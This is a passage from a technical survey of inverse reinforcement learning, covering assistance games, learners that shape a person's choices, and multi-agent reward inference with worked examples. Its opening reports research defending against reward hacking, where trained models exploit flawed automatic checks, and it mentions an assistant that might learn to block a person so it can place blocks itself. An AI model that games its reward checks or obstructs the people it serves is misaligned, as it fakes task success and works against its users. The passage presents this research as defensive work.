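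Researchers have developed other defences against reward hacking for rewards in general. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find exploits in a reward fitted to comparisons and another to detect them, then uses the detector to limit the reward during training. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts each training update to directions typical of runs without hacking, which delayed hacking in maths experiments.

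Human demonstrations can also protect a hand-written check from exploitation. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiply the result of an automatic check, 0 or 1, by a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the answer. An answer that passes a faulty check but looks unlike anything a person would write might receive a reward of 0.02, while a genuine solution receives 0.5. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed check, this method raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, while training on the check alone produced a model that exploited the flaw.

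The same combination helped the model fix faulty programs, where the discriminator learned from 22,000 human repairs. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as a person's. Training on the program tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite the whole program. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small without improving accuracy. Damani and colleagues suggest that the small size of an edit is easier to see in a human repair than the reason it works.

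## When the person and the learner act together toward one goal

A person who shares a task with a learner reacts to what the learner does, as the driver reacts to a merging car. The learner has to help during the task, so it can't wait for a full set of trajectories. It usually shouldn't copy the person either, because the two have different jobs. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that opens doors for someone in a maze who can't open them. If the robot imitated this person, it would head for the exit instead of opening doors.

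A robot that learns a person's reward shouldn't adopt it as its own. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that learns from someone's mornings that they want coffee. The robot should aim to get the person coffee, not to want coffee itself.

### Evidence that depends on the learner

Suppose a corridor has a series of junctions, each with a left and a right door. The person's goal is either left or right at every junction, and the robot starts by giving each possibility a probability of 0.5. After each step it applies Bayes' rule, with its own action $a^R$ (which doors it opened) as part of the condition:

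$$\frac{P(\text{left goal} \mid \text{step})}{P(\text{right goal} \mid \text{step})} = \frac{P(\text{left goal})}{P(\text{right goal})} \times \frac{P(\text{step} \mid \text{left goal}, a^R)}{P(\text{step} \mid \text{right goal}, a^R)}.$$

When both doors are open, the person takes the one that suits their goal 90% of the time. A step left is then nine times as likely if the goal is left than if it is right, so the belief that the goal is left moves from 0.5 to 0.9. A second step left moves it to about 0.99. When only the left door is open, the person goes left whatever their goal is. A step left is then equally likely under either goal, so the belief should stay at 0.5.

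A learner that ignores its own influence would use the 90% figure in both cases and move to 0.9. If it then kept opening only the left door, every junction would seem to confirm its guess, even if the person wanted to go right.

A robot that handles the evidence correctly still has to decide how much evidence to collect. Suppose it earns 1 whenever the person goes through the door they want, and loses 0.2 whenever it opens both doors. When it believes there is a 0.5 probability that the person wants the left door, it opens both, because that earns 0.7 on average and opening one earns 0.5. If the person goes left, that probability rises to 0.9, and at the next junction opening only the left door earns 0.9 on average, against 0.7 for both. But a robot that switches to one door has a 10% chance of being wrong about what the person wants, and will never find out. Opening both doors once more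 increases its expected total reward if at least four further junctions remain. To work this out, the robot has to plan for what it might learn as well as for where the person might go.

### Learning before the trajectory has ended

The door robot can update after every step because it has only two candidate goals and is given a model of the person. Fitting a reward with many parameters is harder, since the usual gradient compares complete trajectories. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) adapts this gradient to a trajectory that is still in progress.

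Liu and Zhu use the learner's policy to complete the person's trajectory from the current point, then compare the result with a complete trajectory that the same policy produces from the start. Comparing only the person's steps so far with the same number of steps by the learner's policy would treat the current step as the last one and ignore where the person may be heading. The learner makes one policy update and one reward update for each step it observes, so it can keep pace with the person.

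One unfinished trajectory is very little data, so the method also penalises rewards that are far from a starting reward learned on 50 related tasks. On a simulated running robot with an unknown target speed, the learner performed about as well as the demonstrator after seeing 400 of 1,000 steps. Without the starting reward it needed about 900 steps, and the version that compared only the beginnings never performed as well as the demonstrator. With a simulated investor trading at real 2021 share prices, the learner came close to the investor's return after 140 of 252 trading days. In all these tests, the learner only observed. A learner that also opened the doors would have to include its own actions in the model of the person, as described above.

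### A game with one reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the joint problem as a Markov game, an MDP in which several agents choose actions. The person and the robot receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions. Only the person knows $\theta$, which could specify whether the goal is on the left or the right. The robot has a prior over $\theta$ and observes what the person does. Researchers call this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning or, more often now, an assistance game. The shared reward suits a robot that helps a person, but not a car and a pedestrian who want to cross the same junction in different directions.

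Because the person and the robot share the reward, nobody has to add a bonus for asking or explaining. The robot gains from learning $\theta$ whenever that would improve its later actions, and the person gains from making $\theta$ clear for the same reason.

Solving a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision-maker can't see part of the state, gives the best pair of policies. Here the hidden part is $\theta$, so with 100 states and 10 possible rewards, the POMDP has 1,000 states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this reduction and show that the robot needs to remember only its current belief about $\theta$, not the whole history. POMDPs are hard to solve, but this one is much easier than a general game between two partners with private information.

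The main result of "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" is that a person who is teaching should not simply act optimally. In the paper's example, the person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot's prior over $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1.

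Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that staples are worth slightly more. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is somewhere below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they earn 1.00. A robot that expects expert behaviour infers that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

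| Person makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 later. Making one of each is better when $51 \ge 92\max(\theta, 1-\theta)$, that is, when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). Outside that range, the expert choice is best. Averaged over the prior, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, so the example proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but not that the loss is usually large.

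### Demonstrations chosen to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how much teaching can help in a larger problem by simulating a robot on a grid where the reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features. The person steered the robot for the first half of the task, and the robot then continued alone from a random position. It inferred the reward by maximum entropy fitting, without accounting for the possibility that the person was teaching it.

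The simulated person chose a trajectory $\tau$ by trading reward against clarity:

$$\max_\tau \;\; \theta\cdot\phi(\tau) \;-\; \eta\,\big\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\big\|^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the demonstration's feature totals, and $\phi_\theta$ is the average totals the robot would expect from someone with reward $\theta$. The weight $\eta$ sets how much reward the person will give up for clarity. In one example with two good areas, an expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The teaching demonstration visited both areas.

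Across 500 random rewards, teaching demonstrations beat expert ones on every measure, including how much return the robot lost by acting on the reward it inferred. Teaching worked best when the robot modelled the person as moderately noisy. A robot that models the person's behaviour as random learns nothing from it. If the robot models the behaviour as perfect, many rewards lead to the same predicted path, so the person cannot show the robot which of them is correct.

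A program played the person throughout and knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path, so the result concerns what good teaching could achieve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real people and robots can't agree on a pair of policies in advance, and they leave open how the two would arrive at matching ones.

### Should the robot expect to be taught?

If people do choose informative actions, a robot could learn more by interpreting them that way. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a case where a person and a robot succeed only if the robot does this. The two are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner has one left to add. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

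Suppose the person wants A, and the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in A. The person puts a block at the side. A robot that reads this literally, as the action of someone building alone, reasons that a person who wanted A would always do this and a person who wanted B would do it half the time. Its belief in A rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3},$$

so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side and also completed B. Nothing the person can do at this point gets them A, however rational the robot thinks they are. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this happens whenever the initial belief in A is below one third.

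A robot that expects the person to teach it draws a stronger conclusion. Someone who wanted B could have put their block on top, which would have ruled out A and made the robot's next move safe. Since the person didn't do that, the robot becomes certain that they want A and puts its block at the side.

This reasoning requires the person to choose quite consistently. With the robot's own noise parameter set to 1, its belief in A reaches only 0.31 if the person's rationality parameter is 1, but 0.71 if that parameter is 5. In general, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if each goal has its own signalling actions and using them doesn't reduce the reward. The office-supplies example doesn't meet the second condition, because the signal reduces the reward by 0.02. The method takes little computation where it applies, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested it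 only on the block example, with no human participants.

The risk is that the robot assumes the person is teaching when they aren't. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that in any game with a shared reward, reading the person literally is more robust to a wrong assumption about them, and their experiments with human data support this. To see why in the blocks example, suppose people want A 20% of the time, as the robot expects, and those who act as if alone start B at the side half the time.

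| Robot's reading | Correct shape if people teach | Correct shape if they act as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80% | 80% |
| Expects teaching | 100% | 60% |

The literal robot always builds B, regardless of how people behave. The other robot builds A whenever someone starts at the side, including the 40% of cases where a person who wasn't teaching wanted B. It does better than the literal one only if more than half of the people teach.

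Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that a robot which responds to signals gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is wrong. This is true of the blocks, where a person who knows how the robot interprets each move can get either shape. The argument is stronger for a robot that someone uses every day than for one that works with a new person each time.

### Scaling assistance games

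For years, researchers solved assistance games only in small grid worlds with about ten possible rewards or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, moved to Minecraft, a building game. The person and the assistant build a house, but only the person sees the plan. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid of cells, each holding one of ten block types, so there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Both players get 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 for each mistake.

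Laidlaw and colleagues started with PPO, a standard policy gradient method. Assistants trained with it could build a house from a known plan but hardly helped when the plan was hidden. An assistant that doesn't yet know the goal mostly places wrong blocks, so it mainly learns to do nothing early in training. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

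AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. It also suggests actions and estimates how well the task is going. A tree search, adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero, uses these outputs to simulate possible futures and choose an action. The table shows results with a simulated person on houses that the assistant had not seen in training.

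| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Removing the search after training made no difference to the scores, so the gain comes from better training and not from extra computation during play.

The assistant's training depends on the simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models of them. Models trained purely to maximise reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. Cloned models predicted actions well, but their errors compounded, and after 20 minutes the best of them had finished 71% of a house, compared with 95% for people. Adding a search for reward to the cloned model raised this to 91% while keeping nearly the same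 prediction accuracy. Assistants trained with such models also worked best with the other simulated people.

Real people then built the same house several times under different conditions. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, an expert human assistant at 4.0, and an assistant fine-tuned to imitate the expert at 1.7. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them. The imitating assistant had learned from only a few sessions, so its low score is better evidence about imitation with so little data than about imitation in general.

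AssistanceZero learns the best response to a fixed model of the person, so it doesn't address how two partners adapt to each other. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this in a simpler setting in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In every round, the person sees a new goal and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The person's action therefore has to both earn reward and signal the goal to the assistant. With ten goals and ten actions for each partner, there are $10^{20}$ possible pairs of policies.

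Their algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the pair earns at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity is false. Halving the average shortfall from the 63% level takes about 16 times as many rounds if the partners learn separately, and about four times as many if they agree beforehand on how sequences of the person's actions translate into policies for the assistant. The guarantee requires the person to follow the algorithm too, so it suits two machines better than a machine and a person.

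### A learner that sets the dynamics

In the games so far, the person does most of the work of making the goal clear. The learner can also do this by changing the situation the person is in. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study a game in which the learner announces its policy $\pi^1$ at the start of each episode and the person then plans a response. Both know the dynamics, but only the person knows the shared reward, which depends on the state. If the person takes action $b$, the next state follows the probabilities

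$$p_{\pi^1}(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_a \pi^1(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

When the learner's policy is fixed, the person faces an ordinary MDP. For example, a learner that opens doors is in effect choosing the layout of a maze, and each new policy gives the person a new maze with the same reward. The learner can therefore create the varied dynamics that help to narrow down the reward.

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the learner can create any transition probabilities, the person's optimal response to a single well-chosen learner policy reveals the reward up to scale and an added constant. An example with three places, worth 0, 1 and 3, illustrates the proof. In each place, the person has two options. The safe option leads to each of the three places with probability 1/3, and the alternative differs from place to place.

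| Current place | Alternative leads to place 1, 2, 3 with probability | Average reward there | Average reward, safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worth 0) | 1/9, 6/9, 2/9 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 2 (worth 1) | 5/9, 0, 4/9 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 3 (worth 3) | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4 | 4/3 |

Always taking the safe option is optimal. If the person does so, their choice at place 1 implies that $2r_1 + r_3 \ge 3r_2$, and their choice at place 2 implies the reverse inequality. Together these give $3r_2 = 2r_1 + r_3$, so $r_2$ is one third of the way from $r_1$ to $r_3$. Their choice at place 3 then implies that $r_3 \ge r_1$. The only rewards that fit are 0, 1 and 3, versions of these that are shifted or rescaled by a positive factor, and rewards that are the same everywhere.

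The example also shows how demanding the theorem's conditions are. The person is exactly indifferent at places 1 and 2, and the learner gets the equation only because the person takes the safe option both times. Had they taken the alternative at place 1, both choices would have implied the same inequality, $3r_2 \ge 2r_1 + r_3$. The learner must also already know the reward to work out the probabilities in the table. Without knowing it, the learner can still check a guess by building the dynamics for the guessed reward and seeing whether the response leaves any other reward possible. A robot that can only open doors also can't produce arbitrary probabilities.

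### Learning from one maze after another

Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore also give an algorithm that needs no ideal maze. It assumes that the person responds optimally and that the learner sees the whole response, not just one path:

1. Announce a policy and observe the person's response.
2. Write down Ng and Russell's inequalities for that response, using the dynamics that the announced policy created, and add them to those from earlier episodes.
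3. Draw a random direction and use a linear programme to find the reward that lies furthest in that direction among those satisfying every inequality. If this reward is the same everywhere, draw again.
4. Work out the best joint policy for that reward, announce the learner's half of it and repeat.

The algorithm never picks a maze just for the information it would provide. It acts on its current guess of the reward and relies on the person's responses to show when that guess is wrong. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that its average loss per episode shrinks to zero under two conditions. First, whenever a guessed reward leads to a bad joint policy, at least one of the person's optimal responses to the learner's part of that policy must be suboptimal under the guess. Second, the person must break ties between optimal responses at random, so that this response eventually occurs.

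The door robot can violate this condition. If it guesses that the person wants to go left and opens only the left door, a person who wants to go right still goes left. This matches the robot's prediction, so it can repeat its mistake forever. If the person sometimes stood still because going left was no use to them, the robot would discover its mistake.

To test the approach, the researchers built a maze game on a 7 by 7 grid. The person moves a cart, and in each cell the learner unlocks two of the four doors. Three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, lie in places that only the person knows, and each disappears when the cart reaches it. The 49 cart positions and 8 combinations of remaining rewards give $49 \times 8 = 392$ states. A second set of tests used random MDPs with 200 states and four actions for each partner.

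In both, within a few episodes, the learner's loss per episode fell clearly below that of ordinary margin-based fitting to the response in the first maze. The researchers then made the problem harder by making the simulated person Boltzmann-rational with an unknown rationality parameter and showing the learner only single trajectories, which ended with probability 0.1 at each step. A Bayesian version of the method kept improving. More trajectories from the first maze also helped, but much less than trajectories from new mazes.

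These results are good evidence that variety matters. They don't measure how much the learner gained by choosing its policies based on past responses, because the experiments didn't include a learner that announced a new random policy each time. All the people were simulated, and the Bayesian learner assumed the correct kind of noise.

### When the person chooses imperfectly

An optimal person makes planning simple for the learner, because its half of the best joint policy is also the best policy to announce. Kleine Büning and colleagues show that this breaks down with a Boltzmann-rational person. Suppose the person can go straight to a room worth 3 or into a hallway. From the hallway, the learner's policy leads them either to a room worth 1 or to an empty one. With a rationality parameter of 1 and no discounting, the results are:

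| Learner announces that the hallway leads to | Person goes straight to the room worth 3 | Average reward from the start | Reward from the hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room worth 1 | 88% | 2.76 | 1 |
| The empty room | 95% | 2.86 | 0 |

From the starting state, the learner does better by making the hallway worthless, because a noisy person is then less likely to wander into it. But once the person is in the hallway, the room worth 1 is better. No single announced policy is therefore best from both states, while standard planning methods build the best policy state by state and assume that such a policy exists. The threat of an empty room also works only if the person believes it, so a learner that changed its policy whenever someone reached the hallway would soon lose the benefit.

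Kleine Büning and colleagues' solution is an approximate planner that keeps two estimates of each state's value: the person's own estimate, which ignores their future mistakes, and an estimate of what the pair will actually earn. In both test environments, the planner did better than having the learner announce its half of the best joint policy, and the margin was wider when the person made more mistakes. The two approaches did almost equally well at a rationality parameter of 20, where the simulated person was close to optimal.

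## When the person and the learner have different goals

A self-driving car and a pedestrian reach a crossing at the same moment. Each is trying to get across quickly, so they don't share a goal. They aren't opponents, though, because neither gains from the other's delay and both are trying to avoid a collision.

A Markov game with a separate reward for each agent can model the interaction between the learner and the demonstrator. In state $s$, the learner chooses $a_L$ and the demonstrator chooses $a_D$, and the next state is drawn from $p(s' \mid s,a_L,a_D)$. The learner receives $r_L(s,a_L,a_D)$ and the demonstrator receives $r_D(s,a_L,a_D)$, which can be related in any way. The learner knows its own reward but has to infer the demonstrator's, and it has to find a policy that earns a good return while the demonstrator is also acting.

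Reduced to a single decision, the crossing might look like this, with the car's reward first and the pedestrian's second.

| | Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car yields | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Car drives on | −10, −3 | 1, 0 |

If the pedestrian steps out in front of a car that isn't slowing down, the car has to make an emergency stop, which is bad for both. The numbers don't account for the law, which may give the pedestrian right of way.

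### Behaviour that depends on the learner's policy

Suppose the pedestrian knows how often the car yields and responds soft-optimally with $\sigma = 1$. Compare this cautious pedestrian with a careless one, who gets a reward of 1 for crossing whether or not the car yields.

| Car's policy | Cautious pedestrian crosses | Careless pedestrian crosses | Car's average reward, cautious | Car's average reward, careless |
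|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 73% | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| Drives on half the time | 27% | 73% | −0.98 | −3.5 |
| Always drives on | 5% | 73% | 0.48 | −7.0 |

A car that has always yielded can't tell the two apart, however many crossings it records. If it wrongly concludes that the pedestrian is cautious and starts driving on, it loses 7.0 per encounter. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove that some games have this problem under every fixed learner policy, so even unlimited data from one policy can't guarantee a reward good enough to plan with.

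The reason is that the demonstrator's choices reveal only an average. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the identifiability results for a single soft-optimal agent carry over only to

$$\sum_{a_L} \pi_L(a_L \mid s)\, r_D(s,a_L,a_D),$$

the demonstrator's reward averaged over what the learner might do. If the car drives on half the time and waiting is worth 0, a crossing rate of 27% means that crossing is worth −1 on average. Rewards of 1 before a yielding car and −3 before a moving one fit, but so do −1 and −1. The record from the always-yielding car fixes the first number at 1, and the second must then be −3.

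### Several equilibria

The car usually adapts to the pedestrian as well. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither agent can gain by changing only its own. With the cautious pedestrian, the crossing has two equilibria without randomness. In one, the car yields and the pedestrian crosses. In the other, the car drives on and the pedestrian waits. In a third equilibrium, the car drives on 25% of the time and the pedestrian crosses 9% of the time. Even a car that knew both rewards exactly wouldn't know which equilibrium the pedestrian expected.

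In a single-agent MDP, all optimal policies earn the same return, so it matters little which one the demonstrator follows. Here, however, the car earns 1 in one equilibrium and 0 in another. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) adds that the set of equilibria need not be convex, so averaging two of them is unsafe. If the car and the pedestrian each independently choose between the first two equilibria with equal probability, a quarter of their encounters end in an emergency stop.

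A learner that observes only one equilibrium also learns little about the rewards. If the car yields and the pedestrian crosses, the learner can conclude only that crossing before a yielding car is at least as good as waiting. Freihaut and Ramponi use the stag hunt as an example, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. If the learner sees both hunt stag, the feasible set includes rewards that make stag the better choice whatever the partner does. Under those rewards, both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. They consider keeping only rewards that preserve every equilibrium of the original game, but computing even one equilibrium can be intractable.

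Freihaut and Ramponi instead give both agents an entropy bonus. This leads to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent is soft-optimal given the other's policy. They treat this equilibrium as unique, but at the crossing, whether it is unique depends on the size of the bonus. With $\sigma = 1$ there is only one equilibrium, in which the car almost always yields and the pedestrian crosses 73% of the time. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a second equilibrium returns, in which the car drives on 86% of the time and the pedestrian crosses less than 1% of the time.

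Estimating the feasible set from data is also harder than in the single-agent case. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples grows with the product of the agents' action counts, which is 25 for two agents with five actions each and 125 for three. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that estimation can be impossible when the agents play an exact equilibrium. For example, if a pedestrian always crosses when a car yields, crossing may be better than waiting by any amount. But if the pedestrian waits one time in a million, an exact equilibrium requires the two options to be equally good. The feasible sets in these cases are very different, but no realistic amount of data would show which case is true.

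The problem becomes learnable if every action that an agent uses has some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, about 300 observations give a 95% chance of seeing a given action at least once. After that, halving the error in the set takes about four times as many observations. Barbara and colleagues also show that approximate equilibria are learnable without this condition, but closer approximations require more data.

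### Choosing policies for what they reveal

A learner that takes part in the game can vary its own policy to learn more about the demonstrator's reward. Bergerault and colleagues study a repeated game in which the learner announces a policy and the demonstrator responds with a single soft-optimal choice. The demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner first tries a range of policies, then fits the weights by maximum likelihood and announces the policy whose response should be most informative about the weights that are still uncertain.

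The learner's loss is how much worse it does by planning with the estimated reward, given that the demonstrator will respond to the plan. This loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ interactions, and no algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. The guarantee requires a warm-up whose length grows exponentially with the size of the rewards relative to the noise, because a demonstrator with strong preferences rarely tries anything but the preferred actions.

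In a simulation of rangers and poachers, the active learner roughly matched or beat every alternative, including one that announced a new random policy each time. The cooperative maze experiments did not include that comparison. Bergerault and colleagues leave games with many steps as an open problem.

### The bi-level method

Mao and colleagues do handle many steps, and they allow any relation between the two rewards. Their method uses adjustable parameters $\theta_L$ and $\theta_D$ for the learner's and the demonstrator's rewards:

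1. Start with random parameters and train a joint policy for the game they define.
2. Play the learner's half of that policy with the real demonstrator and record the trajectories.
3. At the lower level, adjust $\theta_D$ to make the recorded behaviour more probable.
4. At the upper level, adjust $\theta_L$ to raise the learner's own return, measured with its true reward.
5. Train a new joint policy and go back to step 2.

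Mao and colleagues fit $\theta_L$ even though the learner already knows its reward. They want the final joint policy to be one that some pair of rewards would produce, so they use $\theta_L$ as adjustable parameters for the learner's behaviour.

The lower level minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_L,\theta_D) = -\sum \log \pi_{\theta_L,\theta_D}(a \mid s) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta_D\|^2$$

over the new trajectories. Apart from the small penalty, its gradient is the familiar difference between predicted and observed feature totals, now computed under the joint policy. The method doesn't wait for this fit to converge. In the setting used for the proof, it takes one gradient step per round for the first 16 rounds and two per round until round 256.

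The upper level is harder, because a change in $\theta_L$ also changes the $\theta_D$ that the lower level will settle on. Suppose raising $\theta_L$ by one unit directly adds 2 to the learner's return. If it also leads the lower level to raise $\theta_D$ by 0.5, and each unit of $\theta_D$ lowers the return by 6, the net effect is $2 - 3 = -1$, and the learner should move the other way. The gradient that includes this indirect effect is called the hypergradient. With $F$ for the learner's return, it is

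$$\frac{dF}{d\theta_L} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_L} - \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_L\,\partial\theta_D}\left[\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_D^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta_D}.$$

The formula treats the recorded trajectories as fixed, even though the demonstrator would have behaved differently with a different learner. This difference shows up only when the method plays the next round.

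Calculating the second derivatives exactly takes computation that grows with the square of the number of steps in a trajectory. Mao and colleagues estimate them by random perturbation, which makes the growth linear. To estimate the slope of a function $G$, the method shifts all the parameters at once by a small multiple $p$ of a random vector $\Delta$, first forwards and then backwards:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{G(\theta + p\Delta) - G(\theta - p\Delta)}{2p\,\Delta_i}.$$

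If the true slopes are 3 and 1, the perturbation $(1,1)$ gives estimates of 4 and 4, and $(1,-1)$ gives 2 and −2. Both pairs of estimates are wrong, but they average to the true slopes. Perturbing 100 parameters one at a time would require training 200 new joint policies, whereas perturbing them all at once in a random direction requires training two.

This shortcut works less well for the matrix that the hypergradient formula inverts. A single perturbation gives a rank-one matrix, which has no inverse if there are two or more parameters. Mao and colleagues assume that a suitable perturbation makes the matrix invertible, but that would require averaging over several perturbations or adding a correction.

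Their main theorem bounds the average squared size of the hypergradient over $K$ rounds by a constant times $1/\sqrt{K}$. It assumes rewards that are four times continuously differentiable in their parameters, and its proof also relies on the lower-level loss being strongly convex, which a neural network reward doesn't guarantee. Even where the theorem holds, a small hypergradient means only that small changes no longer help. A car that always yields earns 0 and would earn less if it drove on 1% of the time, so it would keep yielding, even though always driving on would earn 0.48 with the cautious pedestrian.

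The proofs also derive the joint policy from the sum of the two rewards, as if the agents were a team. At the crossing, with $\sigma = 1$, that policy would choose "yield and cross" and "drive on and wait" 42% of the time each, as though a traffic light coordinated the agents. Between an attacker and a defender, the rewards would mostly cancel, so the sum would show little about what either wants. The security experiment trained the two policies by Q-learning instead, so the theorem may not describe the method used in the experiments.

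### Four simulated tests

Mao and colleagues tested the method in four environments. In the particle task, the learner controls two agents that try to reach a landmark while keeping an adversary away from it. In the StarCraft task, two units with a shared reward fight a stronger enemy. In the human–robot task, a robot and a simulated human cross paths at a crosswalk on the way to different destinations. In the security task, an attacker tries to compromise eight connected machines while a defender blocks one connection at a time.

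The table gives the learner's return. The second column is for policies trained with both true rewards. The third is for policies trained with rewards fitted to demonstrations by both agents, which the bi-level method doesn't receive.

| Task | True rewards known | Demonstrations by both | Bi-level method | Goals assumed shared | Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
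| Particles | 5.03 | 5.12 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft | 19.01 | 18.89 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Human–robot | −20.22 | −20.63 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Security | −16.96 | −17.08 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

In the crosswalk task, the bi-level method came close to the result with known rewards, while assuming a shared goal more than doubled the loss. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning did worst, but its test was hard because its demonstrator had been responding to a learner with a randomly chosen reward. Assuming a shared goal did no harm in StarCraft, where the goal was shared.

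In the particle experiment, a good method should give the learner a score close to 5.03, its score with known rewards, so 13.09 is not a better result. The experiment computes both agents' policies from the fitted rewards and then scores them with the true ones. An adversary with a badly fitted reward is a poor opponent, so the learner's score rises. The adversary's own return fell from −18.91 with known rewards to −22.19 under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. When the method assumed shared goals, both agents scored higher than with known rewards, which is also a sign that the fitted game differs from the real one.

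The same procedure limits the crosswalk result. The robot's −21.09 comes from an encounter with a human reconstructed from the fitted reward, not from a trial of the final policy with the original simulated human.

Mao and colleagues report that their final returns are within 5% of those of both better-informed methods. This is true of every comparison in their table except one in the particle task, where 4.84 is 5.5% below 5.12. Returns in that task varied widely over the ten runs, so the difference has a standard error of about 1.4. The exception therefore means little, but the runs are also far too noisy to establish a match within 5%.

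All the demonstrators were programs, and the learner could return to them in every round with a new policy. A real pedestrian would have to face a car whose reward starts out random. The method also needs a multi-agent training run for each candidate pair of rewards. The perturbations alone require at least four runs per round, or 200 over the 50 rounds of the particle task. The learner must also see the whole state, including anything that affects the pedestrian's decision.

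### Attackers and defenders

In a fully competitive (zero-sum) game, the learner's reward is the negative of the demonstrator's, so a defender who knows its own reward also knows the attacker's. An outsider watching both sides still has to infer the rewards, as does a defender who doesn't know which machines the attacker values.

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, study this case with entropy bonuses on both sides. A zero-sum game, unlike the crossing, has only one quantal response equilibrium, whatever the size of the bonus. Their method estimates both agents' policies from the record and then finds the reward weights by least squares. If the attacker and the defender each choose among 10 connections, their policies supply 18 equations, while a full table of rewards has 100 entries. The solution is unique only if there are as many independent equations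 as weights, so the reward can have at most 18 weights. Liao and colleagues extend the method to Markov games, where they also estimate the transition probabilities.

An attacker may have a reason to mislead the learner. It could ignore a valuable machine for a while to persuade the defender to leave that machine unguarded. Neither Bergerault and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues allow for this, because their demonstrators respond to the learner's current policy without considering what the learner will infer.

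A pedestrian may also be trying to infer the car's objective. In *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning*, Soltanian and Zhang (2025) warn that treating one side as a fully informed expert can bias the estimates and cause coordination to fail. In their method, each agent models how the other is learning while inferring the other's objective.

### Evidence from real people

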